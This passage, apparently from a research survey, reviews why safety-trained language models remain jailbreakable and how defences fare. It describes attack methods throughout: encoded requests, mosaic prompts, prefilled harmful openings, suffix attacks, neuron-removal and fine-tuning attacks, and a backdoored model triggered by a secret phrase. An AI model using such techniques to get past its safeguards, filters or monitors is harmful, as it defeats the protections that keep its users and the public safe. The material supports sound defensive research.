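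Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers, 100 of them harmful, with p at 10% and ε at 0.05. Then a is about −0.1 and Φ is about 0.93. If training spread models evenly, so that D is 1, an attacker of this strength could jailbreak at least 93% of them. If D is 15 or more, the formula gives no guarantee. The purpose of safety training is to make D large, and in 999 dimensions, training that confined models to a safe region half as wide in every direction would make D equal to 2^999. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem about images has the same weakness.

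The assumption about ε is also a problem, because assuming that an attacker can always find wording that moves the model a certain distance towards harmful answers is close to assuming that jailbreaks exist.

Su and colleagues explain more persuasively why ordinary safety training leaves harmful answers possible. A standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the model for answers that people prefer and penalises it for diverging from the original model. The optimal trade-off multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential function of its reward, then rescales. This can make a harmful answer millions of times rarer, but can't reduce its probability to zero.

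They therefore changed the penalty so that, for harmful requests, it compares the model's answers with those an earlier version of the model would have given if told to follow ethical guidelines. Averaged over eleven kinds of test, from plain requests to automated attacks, the attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on one standard set of harmful requests and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. The improvement fits their diagnosis, but it is modest.

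Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, looked for a minimum rate of harm that remains when developers add simple filters to models trained in this way. As the filters made more queries, the measured rate of harmful output fell, then levelled off above zero for every model. However, they identified harmful answers by keywords that can also appear in harmless ones, so some of the remaining "harm" may be measurement error. The filters were also much simpler than a trained safety classifier.

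### Can some input produce any output?

A function is surjective if every possible output comes from some input. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proved that most modern transformers, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, are surjective. If that held for typed text, every harmful answer would have a prompt that produces it.

The proof relies on a design feature called pre-layer normalisation. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, rescales it to a standard size, applies some function f to the rescaled list, and adds the result to the original:

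g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

LN is the rescaling step. Since the rescaled list can't be large, f(LN(x)) never exceeds some limit M in size. It is easy to see that g reaches every value when x is a single number. If x is a huge positive or negative number, g(x) is also huge and has the same sign, because f(LN(x)) changes x by at most M. Since g is continuous, it also takes every value in between.

For longer lists, Jiang and Haghtalab use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous function from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was. An input that produces a chosen output y has to satisfy

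x = y − f(LN(x))

The right-hand side has length at most M plus the length of y. It therefore maps a large enough ball into itself, and some x solves the equation. Stacking surjective layers gives a surjective network. The argument doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model, so safety training can't change the result.

The theorem covers networks that accept any list of numbers as input, but a chatbot user can enter only text. The model replaces each token with its own list of numbers, called an embedding, from a fixed table. With 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token prompts. In Llama 3 8B, where each embedding has 4,096 numbers, these prompts are isolated points in a continuous space of 40,960 dimensions. The input guaranteed by the theorem will almost certainly lie between these points, just as the solutions to x² = 2 lie between whole numbers.

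Chatbots also write one token at a time and read each one back before choosing the next, whereas the theorem concerns outputs read at every position at once. Jiang and Haghtalab demonstrated the all-at-once case on GPT-2 by finding embeddings that made the last layer produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which was too recent for GPT-2 to have seen. They also proved that a two-step process, in which the network takes its first output back in as input, is never surjective. That doesn't make chatbots safe, because the outputs they can't reach might all be harmless.

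Short prompts restrict the outputs further. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) examines which texts are out of reach for prompts of a given length when the model always picks its likeliest next token. If no prompt of that length can produce a text this way, none can give it more than a 50% chance under random sampling. With likeliest-token selection, typed prompts of ten tokens can lead to at most about 10⁵¹ different answers, so most of the roughly 10¹⁰² possible texts of 20 tokens are out of reach. But an attacker rarely needs one exact text, since the same recipe can be worded in many ways.

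Even where the theorem applies, the attacker has to know the output in advance, and someone who can specify a bomb recipe word for word already has it. Jiang and Haghtalab answer that many jailbreaks only force the first few words of a compliant reply, after which the model supplies information the attacker didn't have. They consider robots a more serious case, because a robot takes in continuous signals from cameras and other sensors, and an attacker may know exactly which movement would injure someone. Language models that accept images are also closer to the theorem's assumptions, and the image attacks by Carlini and colleagues succeeded every time. However, pixel values have a limited range, while the theorem allows inputs of any size.

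*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves another result about continuous inputs. It treats a model as a real-analytic function, one so smooth that its values in any small region determine its values everywhere. If the ideal responses to harmful inputs follow one such function and the ideal responses to harmless inputs follow another, a model that matches the first exactly throughout some region must match it everywhere, so it can't match the second on harmless inputs.

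The theorem rules out only an exact match. The curve 1/(1 + e^(−1000x)) is real-analytic and never reaches 0 or 1, but it is within 0.00005 of 0 when x is −0.01 and within 0.00005 of 1 when x is 0.01. The theorem does not prevent a model from coming just as close to both ideals.

### Why a fast filter can miss a harmful prompt

If training can't guarantee safety, a developer can filter prompts before they reach the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that for some models, no efficient filter can catch every harmful prompt. In their proof, the attacker hides a request in a form that the model has time to decode but the filter doesn't.

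The hiding place is a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that is quick to set but slow to solve. One version asks for the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, where n is the product of two primes. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to start with r and square t times in a row, and as far as cryptographers know, using more computers doesn't help. With r = 2, t = 10 and n = 77, the remainders after each squaring are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can instead divide the exponent, 1,024, by 6 × 10, keep the remainder of 4, and work out 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use an n with hundreds of digits and a far larger t.

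In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request using the puzzle's answer as the key. To hide the encrypted message in an innocent-looking prompt, the attacker takes a program that writes ordinary prompts and uses the message in place of the program's random choices between plausible next words. Good encryption looks random, so the resulting prompt looks like any other. The model is specially built to recover the choices from the words, solve the puzzle and obey the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't block this prompt without also blocking innocent ones.

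Ball and colleagues also proved versions for stronger filters. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, or the model has a public one, giving the filter more time than the model doesn't help unless the filter can break the encryption. Another version covers filters that check the model's answers, including those that run longer than the model. That proof defines an answer as harmful if solving a puzzle hidden in it reveals something harmful. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) has since restated that version in a more general cryptographic framework.

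These proofs show that such a model could exist, but not that any real chatbot is one. Ball and colleagues accept that their model may seem contrived, but reply that artificial-looking weaknesses have turned into real ones before, as when a thief took over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016 through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. The comparison is a good reason to look for such weaknesses in real models, though it is weak evidence that they exist.

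The difference in computing power matters more in practice. Developers want filters that use far less computation than the model, and such a filter may well miss a request that takes a lot of computation to decode. The theorems don't rule out a filter that reads the model's internal activations. Such a filter might detect the request once the model has decoded it. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come only from filters outside the model.

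Filters on answers are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise, as Ball and colleagues point out. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a case where the developer knew every secret in advance, so a program could block any answer that contained an item on a fixed list of them. The program leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the study eventually failed.

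### Harmful wholes made of harmless parts

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues had already argued in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that checking answers can't be fully reliable, even for an ordinary model, if the model follows instructions well. A user can ask for an encoded answer and decode it afterwards. If the user might know any reversible code, every innocent text could be the encoded form of a forbidden one. A filter that must be certain therefore has to allow everything or block everything.

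The proof simply pairs forbidden texts with permitted ones and treats the pairing as a code. But a code that turned one particular bomb recipe into a poem about spring would have to contain the recipe, so a user who had the code wouldn't need the model. Ordinary encryption avoids this problem but produces gibberish, which a filter can refuse unless the model disguises it as normal text. The program that blocked known secrets stopped every attack people tried, but in principle a model could still get a secret past it by writing the secret in code.

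A user may not need a code to get past a filter. Glukhov and colleagues describe mosaic prompts, in which a user splits a harmful task into harmless parts, requests them in separate conversations and combines the answers. One of their examples is ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Many of its functions, such as encrypting files, have ordinary uses, so a filter that checks one answer at a time may not flag any of them, however accurate it is.

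In theory, even a system with only two permitted answers could leak a forbidden text. One answer would stand for 0 and the other for 1, so the user could learn the text one bit at a time. A text of 1,000 characters, at eight bits per character, would take 8,000 questions. Glukhov and colleagues note that this extreme case depends on weak checks of the user's questions.

In practice, mosaic prompts are most useful to an attacker when the parts are hard to produce and easy to combine. By contrast, a model that supplies only the letters of a harmful text hasn't helped anyone, because a person who can put them in the right order already knows the text.

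This problem is older than chatbots. Glukhov and colleagues mention that Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, where several robots each do something that seems innocent and together poison a person. Pharmacists in the United States record who buys certain cold medicines, because someone could otherwise use small, legal purchases to collect enough to make illegal drugs. A chatbot provider can likewise look at all of a user's requests together. Glukhov and colleagues didn't study such checks in detail, and an attacker could still spread the requests over several accounts or several companies' models. They recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users, instead of hoping for a perfect classifier.

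Another argument relies on a general limit of computation. By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has some given property, so no filter can identify all malicious code without mistakes. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers and real answers, which are finite. Recognising malicious software is still hard in practice.

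Two papers from November 2026 continue this line of argument. One of them, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, presents an impossibility theorem for systems that decide which actions an AI agent may take. It cites a 2025 article, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, which proposes avoiding such results by using machines that always halt. Another approach is to accept errors in one direction. The Linux kernel, for example, runs certain small external programs only if an automatic checker can establish that they are safe, so some safe programs are rejected. A chatbot could be similarly cautious if its users would tolerate the extra refusals.

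*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) uses Turing's undecidability theorem to show that no general method can prove that a system has no successful attacks just because security tests have found none. The same limit applies to operating systems and banking software, which people still protect well enough to use.

### What the proofs explain about real attacks

None of these theorems explains differences like the 40-fold gap in effort that the UK AI Security Institute found between two models, because the proofs apply to both models or to neither. Jiang and Haghtalab argue that the difficulty of finding an attack is not very reassuring, since attackers need only some of their requests to work and jailbreaks are common in practice. The first point is good, but the second is an observation about the models of the time and doesn't follow from their theorem.

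The formula by Wolf and colleagues comes closest to predicting how much effort an attack takes, but it measures effort by the length of the prompt. A service that accepts book-length prompts can hardly block one of 28 sentences. Finding sentences that favour the bad part is harder, because an attacker can't inspect that part directly. In the Llama experiment, a badly behaved copy of the model wrote the sentences. An attacker can make such a copy of an open-weight model, but to attack a closed model they would have to use a different model and hope that it is similar enough.

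The theorems also give little support to the idea that these vulnerabilities are specific to neural networks. A pharmacist can also receive a series of innocent requests that together serve a harmful purpose, and Ball and colleagues' argument applies to any powerful computer protected by a weaker one. Only the results about continuous inputs depend on how the network computes its output, and they transfer poorly to typed text. Jiang and Haghtalab's result doesn't cover all neural networks either, because they proved that some components, such as attention layers without normalisation, are not generally surjective.

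The mixture theorem does describe a vulnerability specific to language models, but the cause is their training data rather than the use of a neural network. A base model that reads 14 vicious sentences will often continue in the same style, as it does with nearly any text, whereas a polite person usually wouldn't. Safety fine-tuning has to override this tendency, and the theorem applies only if the tendency survives. If developers removed the bad examples before pretraining, the model might have no bad part for a prompt to bring out, though a capable model could still work out some harmful answers from harmless knowledge.

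## Which gaps in safety fine-tuning let attacks through, and can they be filled?

Researchers have found specific gaps in safety fine-tuning, and these gaps are the best evidence that jailbreaks come from how developers train models rather than from deep learning itself. If so, anyone who knows what the training missed should be able to predict which attacks will work, and adding the missing examples should stop those attacks without changing the network's design. Experiments on small open models have partly confirmed both predictions.

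### Conflicting goals and unfamiliar inputs

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails and used them to design attacks. One, which they call competing objectives, is that developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these goals can conflict. An attacker can add harmless-looking instructions that are hard to follow while refusing, so that refusing requires the model to do something the rest of its training penalised.

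To test whether the conflict itself mattered, the team compared two such attacks with controls that had the same form but did not make refusal difficult. The attacks got harmful answers from GPT-4 on 22% and 25% of 32 requests, compared with 6% and 0% for their controls.

Wei and colleagues call the other reason mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse. When the team wrote the requests in a common computer encoding, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 did so for only 3%, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding, so GPT-4's greater ability made it more vulnerable to this attack.

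Combinations of simple attacks worked best, with success rates of up to 94% on GPT-4 and 84% on Claude v1.3. On both models, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded for each of the 32 requests, even though the requests came from the two developers' own safety testing.

Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack on it failed, including some that worked on GPT-4. But Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format and remained open to other attacks, so the training seems to have taught it to recognise the format rather than harm.

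Wei and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks may be inherent to existing safety training methods, a narrower claim than Zou and colleagues made about deep learning. They didn't expect larger models to solve the problem, because a larger model trained towards the same conflicting goals would still have the conflict and could interpret more forms of text that safety training would have to cover. They thought developers might need safeguards as sophisticated as the model, and might have to bring human values into pretraining, an approach that *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) takes up. They acknowledged that their evidence was indirect, because they couldn't inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained the models.

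### Refusals that are a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, had both the base and the safety-trained versions of two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, so they could measure what safety training had changed. They took 330 harmful requests and paired each with a harmful answer. They then gave both versions of a model the request and the start of the answer, and compared the probabilities that the two versions gave to the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

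D = sum over tokens v of P_safe(v) · log( P_safe(v) / P_base(v) )

P_safe(v) and P_base(v) are the probabilities that the safety-trained and base models give to token v. Suppose the base model begins its reply with "Sure" 90% of the time and "I" 10% of the time, while the safety-trained model begins with "Sure" 1% of the time and "I" 99% of the time. D is then about 2.2 at the first token. If the two models give identical probabilities at the twentieth token, D is zero there because safety training hasn't changed the model's predictions for that token.

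For both models, D was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer, so safety training had mostly taught the models how to begin their answers.

A second experiment showed why that is enough in ordinary use. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues made its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1% without any safety training. The base model had learned in pretraining that text opening with an apology usually continues as a refusal. Safety training can therefore score well by making a stock phrase more likely, and the safety-trained Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

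The usual training data does little to teach a model to stop partway through a harmful reply. People who write sample answers don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores only the replies the model itself produces, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a reply that starts by complying with a harmful request.

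Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason why fine-tuning mainly changes the start of a refusal. Training raises the raw score behind the correct token's probability in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01, then 1 − p is 0.99. If a later word has a probability of 0.99, then 1 − p is only 0.01. Lyu and colleagues proved that if later tokens are this predictable, gradient descent leaves their probabilities nearly unchanged. Tokens in real refusals are less predictable, with probabilities nearer 0.5, so the theorem probably explains only part of the effect.

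If attacks succeed because of missing training data, adding that data should help. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples in which a reply starts with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switches to a refusal. They further trained the safety-trained Llama on these examples, along with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
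|---|---|---|
| Reply forced to start with 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply forced to start with 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Suffix attack, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Suffix attack, second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Altered settings for choosing tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

This fine-tuning lowered Llama's win rate in a standard comparison with an older model only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. A modest amount of data removed most of the weakness to forced openings, which is evidence against the idea that this weakness comes from the network's design. But the suffix attack of Zou and colleagues still worked nearly one time in five, so shallow training can't be the whole explanation for jailbreaks.

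Lyu and colleagues then found a related gap. They let the reply begin as a proper refusal and inserted a passage from a harmful answer partway through. With a 25-token passage, the attack succeeded 76.6% of the time on a Llama model trained on ordinary refusals, and 18.4% of the time on one with Qi and colleagues' repair. With 100 tokens, the attack succeeded against the repaired model 34.3% of the time. So the repair closed much, but not all, of a gap it wasn't designed for.

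Lyu and colleagues' own repair borrows from adversarial training. For each request, it inserts the harmful passage at 32 random points in a refusal, picks the point where the model is most likely to continue the harmful passage, and trains the model to return to the refusal from there. This cut the success rate of inserted passages to between 2.7% and 5.9%, and the suffix attack's from 34.5% to 2.5%, though the training had included no suffixes. It did no better than the earlier repair against forced openings, and 100 harmful tokens at the start still worked 21% of the time.

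Other work suggests that models can distinguish harmful from harmless text even when they don't refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of a reply into the middle of harmful answers and examined the model's internal activations at those tokens. The activations separated harmful from harmless text more clearly as the answer went on, even though the model was still writing it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting training examples in a planned order roughly tripled the suppression of unsafe tokens overall, including deep into the reply. Both results favour the view that training is at fault, because the network could already represent the distinction.

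However, they don't show that safety is only a thin layer over an unchanged model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that researchers have found localised refusal mechanisms only in particular models and settings. Outsiders also can't run Qi and colleagues' measurement on a commercial model whose parameters are secret.

### Training on attacks, and on what happens inside the model

Developers who add attacks to the training data one by one will always be behind attackers, so they hope a model will learn something general from a few examples. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) tested this with a method that adjusts the strength of selected attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information between tokens. The model rejected 96.4% of attacks after training on plain harmful requests alone, and 96.6% when the training also included human-written jailbreaks and suffix attacks. This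 is encouraging evidence of generalisation, but only to families of attack that already existed.

Latent adversarial training avoids searching through text. It has the same aim as adversarial training for images, but the attacker's change δ applies to the numbers inside the network instead of to pixels. The training program finds the internal change that most disrupts the correct response, then trains the model to respond correctly despite it. Gradients work well for this search because the numbers vary continuously, and a single internal change may represent many different wordings.

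*Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 66 statements adapted from personality tests instead of to harmful requests. The model learned to agree with 45 statements about traits such as following rules and cooperating, and to disagree with 21 about traits such as malice, while the training process disturbed its activations. The training included no examples of specific harms. The table compares the result with standard latent adversarial training, which used about 150,000 harmless examples and 4,500 harmful ones.

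| | Llama 3: original | Llama 3: standard | Llama 3: personality | Llama 2: original | Llama 2: standard | Llama 2: personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix attack succeeds | 27% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 34% |
| Attack refined by another language model succeeds | 26% | 6% | 6% | 21% | 1% | 20% |
| School mathematics score | 75.4% | 45.8% | 73.7% | 24.4% | 7.7% | 24.3% |
| Score on harmless requests | 99% | 92% | 99% | 78% | 13% | 79% |

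On Llama 3, the personality method was nearly as robust as the standard one and did much less damage. When Le and colleagues reversed the statements to teach the model to endorse the bad traits, the attack refined by another model succeeded 38% of the time, more often than on the original. So the content of the statements mattered, not just the procedure.

However, the method barely helped Llama 2. The Llama 3 version also refused 97.3% of a set of harmless requests written to look harmful, only slightly less than the 99.6% refused after standard latent training. The model was still useful for ordinary requests, but some of its robustness may come from refusing anything that looks suspicious.

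### Changing how a model represents harm

A developer can try to make a model unable to continue a harmful answer, rather than training it to refuse better. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced one such method. Training changes the model's parameters so that its internal activations on harmful text point in a direction unrelated to their original one, while its activations on harmless text stay the same. When the trained model starts to produce something harmful, this should disrupt its internal state and make the answer incoherent, however the prompt was worded.

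The idea is attractive because it doesn't depend on anticipating the attacker's prompt. But a month later, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate against the published models after a few changes to the attack that the defence's inventors had used. Schwinn's attacker could alter the token embeddings directly, which a chatbot user can't do, so the result didn't prove that the defence would fail in normal use. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes how attackers have searched for inputs that produce harmful text while the activations look harmless, a related problem for defences that check activations for signs of danger.

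Another weakness is that refusal can depend on a small part of the network. Anyone who has an open model's parameters can find the neurons most responsible for refusing and switch them off, with little effect on the model's other abilities. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, tried to spread refusal more widely. They compared the model's activations on pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts to find the neurons that responded most differently. They then switched these neurons off in stages, starting with the most important, while training the model to keep preferring safe answers, so the rest of the network had to learn to refuse without them. After training, they switched the neurons back on.

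The tests covered four small models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Before the repair, an attack that removed safety neurons scored between 0.71 and 0.81 on a scale where 0 means no harmful help and 1 means full help. Afterwards it scored between 0.11 and 0.33. The average success rate of ten prompt-only attacks also fell, from 42–69% to 13–33%, although the training contained no such attacks. On Gemma-2-2B, the neuron-removal attack scored 0.52 after the same training with no neurons switched off, 0.50 with random neurons switched off, and 0.23 with the full method. This is good evidence that concentrated refusal was part of the weakness.

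Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested an attacker who knows about the defence simply by letting the neuron-removal attack run for 15 rounds instead of five. The scores rose only to between 0.25 and 0.39. The test didn't cover different methods of attack, which a determined attacker would also look for.

### Reasoning before answering

Newer models often write out a chain of reasoning before they reply, so they can consider whether a request is harmful. In a method called deliberative alignment, OpenAI trains a model to reason through its written safety rules before it answers. This might address both problems that Wei and colleagues identified, since a model that works out what an unfamiliar request means can apply a rule to it, and the rules can specify which goal comes first.

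*ShallowDefend* (2026) tests a related approach, in which a model assesses the request and commits to a decision before it writes the reply. The difference between the trained and untrained models was spread across the assessment rather than concentrated in the first few tokens. Overwriting the decision changed how safe the reply was, which shows that the decision affects the reply but also gives attackers a new target.

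Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, are more sceptical about relying on reasoning. They cite studies in which models recognised a request as harmful and then talked themselves into answering it, and others in which attackers exploited the reasoning. The method they test, which Irpan and colleagues introduced in 2025 for models that don't reason in this way, acts before the reasoning starts. It uses pairs of prompts, one a plain harmful request and the other a disguised version, and reduces

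the sum, over layers and over the last few shared tokens, of ‖h(disguised) − h₀(plain)‖²

Here h is the activation in the model being trained and h₀ the activation in the original model. The shared tokens, usually about six, mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. The training makes the model's internal state after a disguised request match its state after the plain version, which it is already more likely to refuse. Each model needed only about 100 pairs of disguised and plain requests, plus some harmless prompts.

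To test the defence, the team used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended model, and gave the attacker 40 attempts at each request. They compared this defence with one that trains on the model's written reasoning and answers. They also trained versions to resist prompt injection, and gave the attacker eight attempts in those tests.

| Model | Jailbreaks: no defence | Jailbreaks: trained on outputs | Jailbreaks: trained on activations | Prompt injection: trained on activations |
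|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 37.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | 63.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% | 96.3% |

The jailbreak results are unusually strong for a defence tested against an attacker trained against it. The defended models also refused at least 98% of the time when the researchers replaced the models' reasoning with reasoning that favoured the harmful request, whereas most models trained on outputs lost their robustness. The defence lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by between about 3 and 8 points. Shah and colleagues didn't test attackers who could use the model's gradients, and the attacking model was fairly small.

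Prompt injection was much harder to stop, even though the attacker had fewer attempts. A likely reason is that a jailbreak has to ask for something harmful, which the model may recognise even when the request is disguised. The injected instruction in this test only asked for a harmless word. The only thing wrong with it was who had written it, so the model had much less evidence of an attack.

### The retest of twelve defences

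In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) carried out the broadest test of whether published repairs hold up. They attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection, most with reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted their methods to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and gradients, and also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

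| Approach | Defence | Success rate of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% |
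| Separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check the attacker doesn't know about | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |
| Hidden check the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every trial |

The rates come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The contrast with earlier results matters more. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for a fixed set of attacks, but the rate rose to 96% in the same setting when the attacker could adapt. The Circuit Breakers result also answers the doubt about Schwinn's test, because this time the attacker used ordinary text. Much the same had happened with image classifiers, when Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose inventors had also tested them.

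Human attackers succeeded in every scenario they tried. On a selected subset of these, the automated search succeeded only 69% of the time. Low success rates for automated attacks, including those that Shah and colleagues report, are therefore weaker evidence of robustness than they seem.

Still, the retest doesn't measure how hard the defences were to break. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked. A defence that made attacks take a hundred times as much computing power could have had the same entry in the table as one that did nothing.

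The retest also left out the kind of training that has lasted best in computer vision. Nasr and colleagues point out that training on a fixed collection of attacks failed for images too, and that real gains came only from generating new attacks throughout training. The training of the three models in the table mostly resembles the fixed-collection kind. Data Sentinel comes closer to the other kind, since it was trained against an adapting opponent, but it still failed. However, one failure of a prompt-injection detector isn't much evidence about refusal training.

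### Is a closed gap progress?

People who think training is at fault can point out that nearly every weakness here had a specific cause, and that fixing the cause helped. Several fixes also worked against attacks they weren't designed for. For example, Qi and colleagues' training on bad openings also removed about three-quarters of the weakness to harmful text inserted in the middle of a refusal, when the inserted passage was short. That shouldn't have happened if closing one gap merely moved the problem elsewhere.

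The opposing view is that developers can't cover every possible input, so each repair leaves other inputs for an attacker to find. Ten simple techniques can form 1,023 combinations, even ignoring their order, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesises that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together. A more capable model also understands more kinds of input. The retest fits this view well, since defences built on different ideas all failed once somebody had a reason to attack them.

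A model could in principle learn to recognise harm without training on every possible input, just as it learns grammar well enough to handle new sentences. But attackers look for the inputs where that learning failed.

An experiment could distinguish between the two views by measuring the money and time needed to find a universal jailbreak. Researchers would take one open model that keeps its dangerous knowledge and repair it over many rounds. In each round, fresh attackers, including skilled people, would use families of attack that the developers had never trained against. If the gaps are filling up, the money and time needed should keep rising even for these unfamiliar families, instead of staying about the same from the first round to the tenth.

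The researchers would also have to keep the refusal rate for harmless requests constant. Otherwise, attacks could become harder just because the model had become less useful. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko found that a competing fix, Deep Refusal, resisted several attacks well but refused 48% of harmless prompts containing words such as "kill".

No experiment on language models has yet done all this. The nine rounds of training in Go come closest. They made KataGo much harder to beat, but new adversaries still found versions of the same trick. For language models, the evidence so far favours the view that training causes many of the known weaknesses. There is much less support for the stronger claim that training alone can make a model withstand a skilled attacker. The activation method that Shah and colleagues tested would be a good place to start testing that claim, because it has held up against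 one adaptive attacker on three models, and nobody has reported testing it against a large group of human attackers.

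## Does safety fine-tuning survive further training?

A jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards without changing its weights. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and companies such as OpenAI have let customers fine-tune closed models on their own data. A durable safeguard would also have to survive that training, whether the goal is to remove refusals or something harmless, such as building a better tutor.

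### How little training it takes

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave two models 330 harmful requests before and after a little further training. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that scored 5.

| Further training | GPT-3.5 Turbo: before | GPT-3.5 Turbo: after | Llama-2-7B-Chat: before | Llama-2-7B-Chat: after |
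|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (harmless instructions and answers) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless instructions and answers) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |

Training GPT-3.5 on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Ten examples can't have taught Llama the answers to half of 330 requests in eleven categories, so the model must already have been able to produce most of those answers. This is good evidence that safety training had suppressed this ability without removing it.

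Fine-tuning on the harmless datasets weakened safety less, but this result matters more to honest developers. The 2023 study suggests that the model may lose some of its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may make it less likely to refuse. Adding safety examples to the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to about 20%, and 1,000 examples worked no better than 250.

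Checking the customer's data or the finished model doesn't solve the problem either. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on ten examples that had no harmful content, and that none of the screening tools flagged, raised its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 87.3%. Qi and colleagues also trained a model that gave harmful answers to 4.2% of the test requests, but to 63.3% when the requests included a secret phrase, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have thought the model fairly safe.

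More recent open models are no more resistant to tampering. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 of them, mostly from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, against nine kinds of tampering. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a general knowledge test by more than a tenth. Without that limit, an attack can produce a model that complies with harmful requests but is no longer capable enough to help with them. Qwen3-8B's accuracy, for example, fell from 59% to 18%.

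Every model scored at least 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters scored 0.86 to 0.90. Two larger models were no more resistant in preliminary tests, with Qwen3-32B scoring 0.86 and Llama-3-70B scoring 0.93.

Harmless training also raised the scores. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after harmless training and 0.85 after malicious tampering. The 0.35 figure probably overstates what happens by accident, because Hossain and colleagues picked the most damaging settings for harmless training too.

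A model's behaviour before tampering poorly predicted its behaviour afterwards. Mistral-7B-Instruct already answered many harmful requests at the start, scoring 0.64, and rose to 0.90. Llama-3-8B-Instruct still reached 0.88, although its model family had much more safety training.

### The elasticity argument

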